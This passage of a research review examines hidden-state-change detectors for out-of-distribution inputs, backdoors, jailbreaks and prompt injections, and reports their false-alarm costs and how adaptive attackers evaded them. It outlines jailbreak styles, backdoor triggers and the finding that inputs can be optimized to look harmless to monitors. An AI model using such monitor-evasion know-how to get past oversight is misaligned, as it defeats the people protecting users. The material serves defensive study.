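Maths problems naturally produce coinciding end points, because problems that look nothing alike can have the same answer. For example, "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both equal 4. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, call this overlap "pattern collapse". Across seven kinds of maths task, they counted an average of 58 distinct tokens in about 5,400 tokens of answers, compared with nearly 2,000 in translations of similar total length.

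Their trajectory volatility (TV) score follows how an answer's distance from ordinary data changes through the network. At each layer l, they average the hidden states over the answer's tokens and compute f(l), the squared Mahalanobis distance of that average from ordinary answers at the same layer. With L transitions, the score is

TV = (1/L) × Σ |f(l) − f(l−1)|

Distances of 1, 9 and 1 across three layers give a score of 8. Distances of 9, 9 and 9 give 0, so an input that is equally far from ordinary data at every layer would go undetected.

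The ordinary data was MultiArith, a set of 600 simple arithmetic word problems. The researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on 360 of them and kept 240 for testing. The far OOD problems came from five areas of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The near OOD problems came from five other sets of school-level word problems. The table gives average results for Llama2-7B. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at 95% recall.

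| Score | Far: AUROC | Far: FPR95 | Near: AUROC | Near: FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV score | 0.988 | 5.2% | 0.926 | 28.4% |
| Perplexity | 0.856 | 53.1% | 0.594 | 86.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, input | 0.759 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 84.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.749 | 75.2% | 0.445 | 86.5% |

With GPT2-XL, the TV score reached 0.935 on far problems and 0.949 on near ones, again ahead of every baseline. A variant that smoothed the path first reached 0.965 on far problems with GPT2-XL but only 0.570 on near problems with Llama2-7B, even with the best of five smoothing settings.

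These large gains fit the idea that the path matters most when end points overlap. It's less clear that the *changes* in distance cause them. None of the baselines averages the same distances over all the layers, so the advantage may come from using the middle layers. The accompanying proof doesn't settle this, because it assumes that states at different layers are independent, but each layer computes its state from the one before.

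The experiment also makes a monitor's task easier, because the two models were fine-tuned on a few hundred near-identical problems, so the range of problems that counts as normal is unusually narrow. In a test meant to resemble live use, the TV score flagged 95% of far problems and 90% of near ones on average, but the researchers had set each threshold with examples from the same unfamiliar dataset. The test also did not measure false alarms on new ordinary problems. Because the score averages over the answer's tokens, a monitor would have to wait for the full answer before checking it.

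The TV score's rank correlation with whether the answer was right was about 0.15 for both models, better than the baselines but too weak to identify individual mistakes.

### Transition surprise: a model of normal transitions

As in the worked example, De la Jara and colleagues learn what normally happens between layers and score departures from it. They use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector, and keep its weights fixed. They fit their method only on ordinary images with class labels such as "cat" or "truck".

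1. They record one vector z(l) for each image at each layer, or at each of a few stages in networks that process images in stages.
2. They average these vectors over each class. The averages μ(1), μ(2) and so on form the "class route", the typical path of a cat picture, for example.
3. They subtract the class route from each image's path. The remainder, r(l) = z(l) − μ(l), is what distinguishes this cat picture from the typical one.
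4. They train a small network to predict r(l+1) from r(l), and record its typical squared error σ² on ordinary images for every entry and transition.

A new image has no label, so the method assigns it to the class whose average final state is nearest. Its transition surprise is then

Σ (r(l+1) − r̂(l+1))² / σ²

where r̂ is the prediction and the sum runs over all transitions and all entries. It is a prediction error about the network's internal states. Dividing by σ² gives more weight to entries that are normally easy to predict.

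For this to work, an image's state at one layer must help predict its state at the next. The researchers tested this with linear predictors on eight encoders and two datasets. The predictors explained between 30% and 77% of the variation on new images, but essentially none when trained on states from mismatched images.

The final detector combines transition surprise with a density score on the final state, both standardized on ordinary images. It uses a straight line to predict transition surprise from the density score, subtracts this prediction from the actual value, and adds 0.3 times the difference to the density score. For example, if an image is 1 standard deviation above average on the density score and 3 above on transition surprise, and the line predicts 0.5, its combined score is 1 + 0.3 × (3 − 0.5) = 1.75.

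The researchers fixed the weight at 0.3 in advance. A later check showed that weights up to about 0.5 would have helped slightly more on average but done more damage in the worst cases.

### How much the path adds to a density score

The 38 encoders included vision transformers, convolutional networks and models trained on captioned images, such as CLIP. The ordinary images came in turn from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) and two versions of ImageNet (larger photographs). Existing detectors were already almost perfect on MNIST, so it was excluded, leaving 152 combinations of encoder and benchmark.

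The researchers added transition surprise to four detectors. Mahalanobis++ rescales every final state to the same length before measuring distance. Relative Mahalanobis compares an image's distance from its class with its distance from ordinary data as a whole. X-Mahalanobis combines several layers, and kNN measures the distance to the nearest ordinary examples. The table gives the average FPR95 before and after adding transition surprise. Near OOD images show objects from classes outside the ordinary data, and far OOD images show subjects such as textures, scenes or house numbers.

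| Detector | Near OOD | Far OOD | Combinations improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis++ | 42.9% → 40.8% | 24.8% → 19.2% | 131 of 152 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 43.6% → 38.0% | 24.1% → 13.7% | 142 of 152 |
| X-Mahalanobis | 46.2% → 45.5% | 22.4% → 18.6% | 106 of 152 |
| kNN | 51.9% → 46.6% | 29.2% → 18.5% | 127 of 152 |

The average gain was modest. Over near and far images together, FPR95 with Mahalanobis++ fell by 4.33 percentage points. Mahalanobis++ improved in all 76 CIFAR combinations, but in only 55 of the 76 ImageNet ones. Some encoders gained far more. With DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 34.9% to 12.5%.

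Near OOD images remain hard to detect because the encoder often places a new kind of object in a plausible known class, and the image then follows that class's usual path through the layers. Even the best combination in the table would have to flag 38% of ordinary images to catch 95% of the near OOD ones, which is too many false alarms for a busy system to rely on that combination alone.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that adding just any score would have worked as well. On 12 encoders and two benchmarks, adding transition surprise to Mahalanobis++ lowered FPR95 by 3.40 points, compared with 3.12 for Relative Mahalanobis and 1.46 for X-Mahalanobis. Adding random noise raised it by 0.79. When the detector already included Relative Mahalanobis, transition surprise lowered FPR95 by another 2.71 points, so the path through the layers provided information that Relative Mahalanobis did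 not capture.

It is less certain whether the gains come from the transitions between layers. They were smallest with X-Mahalanobis, which already draws on several layers and improved in only 74 of 152 combinations on near OOD images. Predictors given the whole earlier path did no better on average than the simple one-step predictor. The method also performed consistently when the researchers shuffled the layers into a different fixed order. They acknowledge that showing that order matters would require comparing the method with an equally powerful detector given the same states as an unordered set.

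The method uses class labels, which conversations with a chat model don't have. In one encouraging ablation, on four encoders with CIFAR-10 as ordinary data, predicting the raw states instead of the class-adjusted ones gave an FPR95 of 17.7%, against 17.2% for the full method. Mahalanobis++ alone averages about 24% on the same encoders, so nearly all the improvement came from modelling transitions rather than from the class routes. But Mahalanobis++ itself used the labels. A path-based detector that worked without it, on five ImageNet encoders, needed the class routes much more (38.1% with them, 46.1% without). Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, covered in the next section, tests layer-to-layer change on language models.

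The method takes little compute, though more than subtracting one state from another. It added 0.29 to 0.36 milliseconds per image on a consumer graphics card, or 6% to 23% of the encoder's own running time. The benchmarks contained no images designed to evade the detector, so how well it would withstand an attacker is unknown from these results.

### Whether the size of the steps is enough

None of these detectors uses the plain length of each step, the cheapest measure of all, and the evidence for it is thin.

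The maths experiments provide the best case for using layer-to-layer change as a signal. Before designing the TV score, Wang and colleagues plotted the average step length at each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers. Steps were small for all the datasets up to about layer 20, then grew. They soon shrank again on the familiar arithmetic problems but stayed long on the ten unfamiliar datasets. The researchers explain that the model has largely finished processing a familiar problem by then. Step length in the last third of the network might therefore be enough to flag unfamiliar problems when a model has a single narrow task. But these curves are averages over whole datasets, and the detection results cover only the TV score, so neither gives a false-positive rate for step length alone.

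Results from the image encoders suggest that step length would be a poor general measure. De la Jara and colleagues compared how far each layer moved the states with how much it rearranged them relative to each other, and found a typical rank correlation of only 0.36. A layer that rotated all the states together would move each one a long way without changing the distances between them, and long steps of that kind are routine processing.

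The clearest negative result is in a paper that argues for the opposite. Mir (2025), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposes that a language model's hidden states behave differently when a statement is a hallucination, meaning fluent but false. One of the measures is "semantic velocity". A small trained network projects the average state at each layer into a space that it shares with sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent a sentence's meaning. After scaling each projected state h̃ to length 1, the velocity is

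V(l) = ‖h̃(l+1) − h̃(l)‖

Average velocity was 0.263 for both true and false statements (p = 0.94). They differed in direction, with the cosine similarity between the final state and a "ground-truth" embedding averaging 0.86 for true statements and −0.29 for false ones, a gap of nearly three standard deviations.

A runtime monitor couldn't use that comparison if the ground-truth embedding represents the correct answer, because the monitor doesn't have that answer. Mir's formal definition instead computes the embedding from the model's own text, which contains no independent evidence of what is true. The training objective also produced part of the gap by pushing the similarity towards 1 for true statements and below zero for false ones.

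Mir's headline AUROC of 0.959 deserves little weight because 800 of the 1,000 samples used to calculate it had also been used to train the projection. In validation, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false statements) was only about 0.73. The detailed results cover a single small model, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Removing the alignment with the reference cut the AUROC to 0.812, whereas removing velocity and acceleration cut it only to 0.938.

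## Backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions: detection rates, false alarms and evasion

Nobody designed the unfamiliar images and maths problems of the previous section to fool a detector. Security researchers have applied the same idea to inputs that someone designed to make a language model misbehave. Such inputs are often unusual, and a wrong response to them can be costly. The research concentrates on three threats:

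- A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word, so ordinary testing tends to miss it.
- A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request that its safety training taught it to refuse.
- A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

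Two detectors use hidden-state change to look for these threats. TaskTracker uses before-and-after change to look for injected instructions, and Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting uses across-layer change to look for backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions.

### TaskTracker: the direction of the change

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced TaskTracker for assistants that retrieve documents to answer a question. It takes the hidden state at the last token twice, once when the model has read only the user's request and once when it has read the request and the document. The detector's input is the difference:

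Δ = h(request and document) − h(request)

TaskTracker uses this whole vector, Δ, rather than its length. A logistic regression multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the document contains an injected instruction.

The classifier's weights make the direction of the change matter more than its size. For example, if Δ has two entries with weights 0 and 1, a change of (5, 0) scores 0, while the smaller change (0, 3) scores 3. A document on a new subject can therefore change the hidden state a lot without raising an alarm, if the change is in a direction the classifier learned to ignore.

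Learning those weights requires labelled data. The researchers built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The inserted tasks in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test data contained jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, none of which appeared in the training data. With a well-chosen layer, the classifier's AUROC still exceeded 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At the earliest layer tested, it was only 0.62 to 0.83.

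A second version comes closer to measuring the size of the change. It uses a small network, also trained on labelled examples, to map the two hidden states into a new space, and the score is the distance between them in that space. On Llama-3 8B, the distance averaged 0.20 for clean documents and 1.30 for documents with an injection. This fits the belief-state experiments, in which distances became meaningful only after a regression had identified the relevant directions.

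Harmless documents that contain requests are harder to distinguish from attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarize 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of instructions but contain no attack on the summarizer. The average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for ordinary clean documents and 1.57 for injected ones. It fell to 0.54 when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation. They conclude that the method detects instructions the model is likely to attend to. The false-positive rate therefore depends on how the application words its prompts.

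TaskTracker's near-perfect AUROC also fell to 0.934 on about 13,000 private examples that differed more from its training data, including very long documents, several languages and code. Training on similar examples raised it to 0.989.

### Fingerprinting: how unusual the change is

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), a method that needs only 200 ordinary examples and no labelled attacks. LCF checks each prompt once, before the model starts its reply.

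1. At the last token of the prompt, LCF subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next layer's: δ(l) = h(l+1) − h(l).
2. It subtracts from each entry of δ(l) that entry's mean on the ordinary examples and divides by the standard deviation. The Euclidean norm of the result is the layer's score, s(l).
3. It standardizes s(l) in the same way, which puts all the layers on a common scale. The result is z(l).
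4. It combines the z(l) of all layers into one number, D, which is a Mahalanobis distance from the average pattern.
5. If D is above the threshold, the service withholds the model's answer and returns a fixed message.

The second step measures how unusual a change is instead of how large it is. Suppose the change between two layers has two entries, which average 10 and 0 on ordinary prompts with standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. A change of (14, 0) has a length of 14 but scores only 0.8, because its first entry is 4 above average and 4/5 = 0.8. A change of (10, 0.5) is shorter, at about 10.01, but scores 5. A change of (0, 0), meaning no movement, would score 2. Min and colleagues found that the most informative anomalies lie in entries that barely vary on ordinary prompts, and those entries have little effect on length.

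The fourth step accounts for layers whose scores normally rise and fall together. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, D is about 8.9, because that combination almost never occurs on ordinary prompts. With 28 to 48 layers and only 200 examples, estimates of these correlations are noisy, so LCF uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls the estimates towards a pattern in which the layers vary independently.

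To set the threshold, LCF leaves out each of the 200 examples in turn, re-estimates the correlations from the other 199, and scores the one left out. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, so LCF should flag about 10% of ordinary prompts.

Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals on Llama-3-8B, including vector norms, cosine similarity, the spread of the model's attention and the KL divergence. They chose the layer-to-layer difference because it separated the groups best, with an average gap of 2.2 standard deviations. That gap would give an AUROC of about 0.94 if both groups followed bell curves of equal width. The result supports measuring change, but it comes from one model, and the best score among 16 candidates is usually partly due to luck.

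Monitoring changed throughput by at most 0.1% on the two models measured. By comparison, LLMScan, a competing detector trained on labelled attacks, needs 65 to 113 forward passes for each prompt.

### Backdoors: what LCF caught and missed

For the main test, the researchers trained backdoors into four open models. They used seven kinds of trigger, from a single odd word to an archaic writing style, and two hidden behaviours: insulting the user and refusing a harmless request. That gives 14 combinations per model and 56 in all. The table shows the average share of attacks that got past LCF.

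| Model | Missed, after exclusions | Missed, all 14 combinations | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The exclusions are one backdoored version of Llama-3-8B and one of Qwen2.5-14B, on which LCF missed 77% and 77.5% of attacks. Min and colleagues left them out because, they say, these versions also misbehaved on clean inputs, so the backdoor was not really hidden. A basic test before deployment would probably expose such a model. But the failure is inherent in the method, because LCF treats any misbehaviour that occurs on the calibration examples as part of normal behaviour. The column with all 14 combinations is the better guide for anyone who hasn't run that basic test.

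Some of the other misses came from combining layers. On Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer separated attacks with one trigger from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but LCF missed 10% of them because the other layers diluted that layer's signal. On Llama-3-8B, where the signal was more scattered, LCF missed 30% of attacks with one trigger and 12% with another.

Watching a single layer is riskier because the best layer is hard to know in advance. It ranged from layer 3 to layer 45, depending on the model and the trigger. A version of LCF that used only the third-from-last layer did slightly better than the full method on Gemma-2-9B, missing 0.1% of attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, it missed 14.2% on average and 70% for one trigger.

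### Jailbreaks and injections

Min and colleagues ran the remaining tests on the same four models without backdoors. They used three kinds of jailbreak. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts cast the model as an AI without rules, softer role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise, and GCG prompts end in a string of gibberish found by an optimization algorithm. A control group contained undisguised harmful requests.

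The injections came from BIPIA, a public benchmark. The researchers used 100 emails and 100 coding questions, each with and without a planted instruction. The instruction either switched the model to another task in plain text or contained malicious code. The table gives the percentage of each group that LCF flagged.

| Input | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
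| DAN jailbreaks | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Soft role-play | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| GCG jailbreaks | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Undisguised harmful requests | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
| Ordinary prompts, jailbreak test | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Plain-text injections | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code in emails | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injected code in coding questions | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |
| Ordinary prompts, injection test | 15–17 | 13–14 | 14 | 15–19 |

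Injected code was hardest to detect in contexts where code is normal. In one missed example on Llama-3-8B, adding malicious code to a coding question made the prompt look slightly more ordinary, lowering its score from 4.24 to 3.65 against a threshold of 5.57.

The results on undisguised harmful requests matter most for judging whether hidden-state change can signal high stakes. On Llama-3-8B, LCF flagged only 27% of these requests, compared with 13% of ordinary prompts. LLMScan, which was trained on labelled examples, reached an AUROC of 0.986 on the same requests, while LCF reached 0.647. So the model's internal processing contains information about harm, but a score for unusualness recovers little of it. LCF did better on Qwen2.5-14B, with an AUROC of 0.937. However, the ordinary prompts came from a general collection of instructions, so differences in topic or phrasing could have helped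 either detector.

LCF also failed to predict false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, its AUROC for identifying the questions a model got wrong was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models. Min and colleagues explain that these inputs aren't unusual, so reading them doesn't displace the model's state.

The three threats tended to cause their largest anomalies at different depths. For DAN and GCG jailbreaks these were in the first six layers, for injections mostly in the middle layers, and for backdoors in the middle or late layers. The researchers call this pattern preliminary, and it has exceptions, such as plain-text injections in coding questions, which caused the largest shifts in late layers on three of the four models. An operator couldn't safely identify the type of attack from the depth of the anomaly alone.

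### Telling attacks from harmless look-alikes

Each injection test compared an email or question with the same text plus an attack, which controls for topic. A separate check ruled out length as the explanation, since longer insertions went with smaller increases in the score. But the clean versions contained no inserted text. In the examples that Min and colleagues print, the attack opens with a bracketed label marking it as an instruction to the assistant. A harmless notice in the same format might also have raised the score.

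This kind of control changes how to interpret the scores of trained probes. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied linear classifiers that read the hidden state of an agent (a model that uses tools such as email and a web browser) just before it acts. They report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. In the usual evaluation, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 on six open models. But a classifier with no access to the model reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers, such as how many steps the agent had taken and how long the texts were.

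Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of harmless cases: the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Adding such cases to the training data and using a better-regularized classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. Most of the reduction came from the added cases, since the same classifier trained without them still flagged 59% and 95%.

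False alarms stayed low in applications the probes had not been trained on, but at the default threshold the new probes detected only 58% of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

These probes read a single state, not a change of state. TaskTracker's subtraction holds the conversation fixed, which should remove the shortcut based on position but not the one based on formatting. LCF uses no labels, so it can't learn from labelled examples of harmless text that resembles an attack. Its operators could only add such text to the calibration examples, which would also make real attacks in that format look more normal.

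A perfect score on BIPIA is also weak evidence about how well a detector would work on agents. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen text-only detectors on BIPIA and on AgentDojo, a simulation of agents doing office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were unrelated (rank correlation 0.01). PIGuard, which had trained on BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA at a 1% false-positive rate but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. LCF saw none of BIPIA's attacks in advance, but Min and colleagues calibrated it for the injection tests on clean BIPIA texts and tested it on no other injection benchmark.

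Other detectors that read internal states have scored lower on newer models and tougher attacks. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five such methods to two recent open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and tested each on 2,000 attacks. Overall AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94.

They also separated successful attacks, which the model obeyed, from unsuccessful ones. On the Qwen model, a measure of how far attention shifts away from the user's instruction reached 0.95 on successful attacks but 0.69 on unsuccessful ones. A probe trained to recognize injected text reached only 0.64 on successful attacks but 0.90 on unsuccessful ones. A detector can therefore raise an alarm for an attack that isn't working. TaskTracker's distances were similar whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so its alarms do little to predict how much harm is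 likely.

### What the false alarms cost

Min and colleagues aimed for a 10% false-positive rate, but the actual rates were higher in every group of tests. They averaged 12.5% to 15.7% for backdoors and ranged from 13% to 22% for jailbreaks and from 13% to 19% for injections. The researchers attribute the excess to the small number of calibration examples, but random variation alone should have put some of these figures below 10%. Part of the excess may come from the method's second step, which computes means and standard deviations from all 200 examples, including the one being left out. That would make the calibration examples look slightly more normal than new prompts do.

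The calibration examples also have to match the kind of text being checked. Statistics from general instructions did not transfer to emails or coding questions, so the injection tests used separate calibration examples for each. Matching them is manageable for a product with one purpose. A general assistant receives emails, code and much else, and any harmless request that its calibration set doesn't cover could cause a false alarm.

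These rates matter because attacks are rare, as in the first section's base-rate example. If a service receives a million requests and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with 95% recall and a 13% false-positive rate flags 950 attacks and 129,870 ordinary requests. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 950/130,820, or 0.7%.

A false-positive rate of 1% would produce 9,990 false alarms and raise precision to 8.7%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one ordinary request in 1,050.

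Raising the threshold to reach such a low false-alarm rate would also lower recall below the detection rates in the tables, which are for the 10% target. Two hundred examples are also too few to set a threshold that strict, because the top 1% of them is two examples and the top 0.1% is less than one. An operator would need thousands of ordinary examples, which are usually easy to collect from live traffic, although some of that traffic may contain attacks.

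Attacks could be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). Their keyword search would miss injections with unusual wording, so the true number is probably higher. At 8 per million, the detector in the example would raise about 17,000 false alarms for every attack it caught.

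False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads four harmless tool outputs and a detector has an independent 13% chance of flagging each one, it will interrupt 43% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.87⁴). Liu measured this effect with text detectors on AgentDojo. One of them, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs, including a message confirming a password change, and would have blocked 59.8% of tasks.

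LCF refuses flagged requests by default, so each false alarm leaves a user without an answer. Sending flagged requests to a slower second check would avoid most of these mistaken refusals. At one second per check, the 130,820 flags in the example would take about 36 hours of computing time.

For injections alone, some text detectors already have far fewer false alarms. In Liu's tests, a small model from Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of those in a second agent benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo's main set. The worst detector, though, flagged over 90% of harmless outputs on the second benchmark. The case for LCF is stronger for backdoors, where the trigger may be an innocent-looking phrase that a text detector is unlikely to flag.

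### Attackers who try to avoid detection

The results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade these detectors. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues tried two evasion strategies against TaskTracker, and both failed. They then helped organize a public contest, which was a much harder test.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which 839 participants wrote emails intended to make an AI assistant send a message without its user's permission. Participants knew in general how each defence worked and got feedback after every attempt. They made 461,640 submissions in two rounds.

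The organizers later ran several detectors on every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool (25,323 in the first round and 3,688 in the second). The table shows the percentage of these submissions that each detector detected.

| Detector | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 14B | 76.1 | 89.6 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 14B | 88.1 | 99.8 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9 | 99.1 |
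| Text classifiers (two versions) | 60.4–67.8 | 42.5–48.7 |
| Language model as judge | 99.4 | 96.5 |

TaskTracker did better than the text classifiers but, in the first round, worse than the judge, which costs much more to run. The percentages probably overstate how well all the detectors work, because participants aimed each submission at one set of defences, not at every detector in the table. The false-positive rate was higher on realistic text. The contest thresholds were meant to keep it below 5%, and two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7% of 1,000 real business emails from Enron.

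A high detection rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will get past it. In the first round, teams that eventually beat TaskTracker made an average of 159 submissions before their first success, compared with 89 for the text classifier and 506 for the judge. Limiting how often one sender can reach the assistant would make any of these detectors more effective.

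Min and colleagues tested LCF against an attacker who knows exactly how it works, using three backdoors in Llama-3-8B at increasing levels of evasion pressure. Each table cell gives the percentage of attacks missed by the full method, then by the version that monitors one layer.

| Pressure | BadNet (one-word trigger) | Sleeper (contextual phrase) | VPI (instruction prefix) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
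| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Mild | 0 / 27.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium | 15.5 / 97 | 2 / 98.5 | 0 / 35 |
| Strong | 16.5 / 90 | 4 / 97 | 76.5 / 100 |

Using all the layers clearly helped, since the single-layer version had nearly failed on two of the backdoors by the medium level. LCF caught every VPI attack at the medium level but missed 76.5% at the strong level, so good results under medium pressure didn't predict results under strong pressure. This is a counterexample to Min and colleagues' suggestion that evasion reaches a natural ceiling. They based that suggestion on BadNet and Sleeper, which evaded detection only slightly more often under strong pressure than under medium.

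This test covered only backdoors, which an attacker has to build in before the model is deployed, and it used one model with one hidden behaviour. Min and colleagues left evasion by jailbreaks and injections to future work. Attackers who use those methods need to change only the text they send. Kale and Vishwanath cite research showing that inputs can be optimized to make hidden states look harmless to a monitor.

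## Long reasoning traces: when a larger change means a better answer

TaskTracker and LCF check hidden states before the model starts to reply. Reasoning models write a reasoning trace, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. The hidden state keeps changing throughout the trace, so a monitor has much more change to measure. Two research groups have tested whether the amount of change indicates if the final answer is right. One found more change when the answer was wrong, and the other found more when it was right.

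Both findings can be true, because one group added up the movement and the other averaged it.

### Adding up the change over a trace

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, divided each trace into segments of 500 tokens. At every layer they averaged the hidden states within each segment, which turns a trace of 10,000 tokens into a path through 20 averaged states. If s(n) is the averaged state of segment n and N is the number of segments, their three scores at one layer are:

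- Net change: ‖s(N) − s(1)‖ / N
- Cumulative change: Σ ‖s(n) − s(n−1)‖
- Aligned change: the average cosine similarity between each step, s(n) − s(n−1), and the overall displacement, s(N) − s(1)

Net change is the change in hidden state from the start of the trace to the end, divided by the number of token segments. Cumulative change adds up the changes from one segment to the next. Aligned change measures how closely the direction of each step matches the overall direction of the trace, and equals 1 if every step matches. The researchers averaged each score over all layers.

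They generated five traces per problem with each of three open models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B. The problems were 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 contest maths problems (AIME 2025) and 180 travelling-salesman puzzles, where the model must find the shortest route through 6 to 13 points. The table shows how well a high value of each score predicts a right answer, measured by AUROC and averaged over models and benchmarks.

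| Score | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Cumulative change (sign reversed) | 0.74 |
| Aligned change | 0.73 |
| Net change | 0.71 |
| Across-layer change, angle | 0.67 |
| Gap between the model's top two answer tokens | 0.59 |
| Across-layer change, size | 0.58 |
| Perplexity of the answer token | 0.49 |
| Entropy of the answer token | 0.44 |

Vilas and colleagues reversed the sign of cumulative change because it was larger for wrong answers. Cumulative change had a rank correlation of −0.38 with correctness, compared with +0.28 for net change and +0.32 for aligned change. They conclude that the hidden state ends further from where it started, and gets there more directly, when reasoning succeeds than when it fails.

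The table overstates the advantage of the hidden-state scores over entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, so a high value should indicate a wrong answer. Reversing entropy's sign too would raise its result from 0.44 to 0.56, still well below 0.74.

The results behind these averages also vary widely. With Qwen3-14B, cumulative change had an AUROC of 0.947 on the maths problems but only 0.655 on the science questions. On the same 30 maths problems, larger across-layer change went with right answers in the DeepSeek model (AUROC 0.795) but with wrong answers in Qwen3-14B (0.295).

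### StALT: averaging the change per token

Furuya and Tanimura measured change between single tokens instead of 500-token segments. Their score, Spatiotemporal Amplitude of Latent Transition (StALT), is an average of across-token change that gives more weight to layers where across-layer change is large:

StALT = average over t of Σ w(t, l) × ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

The sum runs over layers, with weights w(t, l) that are proportional to exp(‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖) and add up to 1 at each token. Because the exponential grows fast, one layer usually gets almost all the weight. If across-layer change is 30 at one layer and 20 at another, the first gets a weight of 0.99995. In ten combinations of model and benchmark, using only the layer with the largest across-layer change at each token changed the AUROC by at most 0.0003. StALT is therefore close to the across-token change at that layer, averaged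 over tokens.

Furuya and Tanimura tested five reasoning models and two non-reasoning models on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500), GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. In the reasoning models, traces that ended in a right answer usually had *higher* StALT. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) describes an earlier method that computes a "kinetic energy" from successive hidden states and also treats a higher value as a sign of sound reasoning.

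For each case, the table gives the AUROC for StALT and then for the number of tokens, where shorter traces count as more likely to be right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B (non-reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.67 |
| MATH-500 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.56 / 0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.73 | 0.56 / 0.72 |
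| GPQA Diamond | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| MMLU-Pro, other subjects | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.69 |

StALT worked best on the Qwen3 family, where Furuya and Tanimura had first noticed the pattern. Counting tokens did better than StALT on all five benchmarks for SmolLM3 and gpt-oss. StALT was also weaker on subjects such as law and history, where answers depend more on recall than on reasoning, and it was close to chance on the non-reasoning models.

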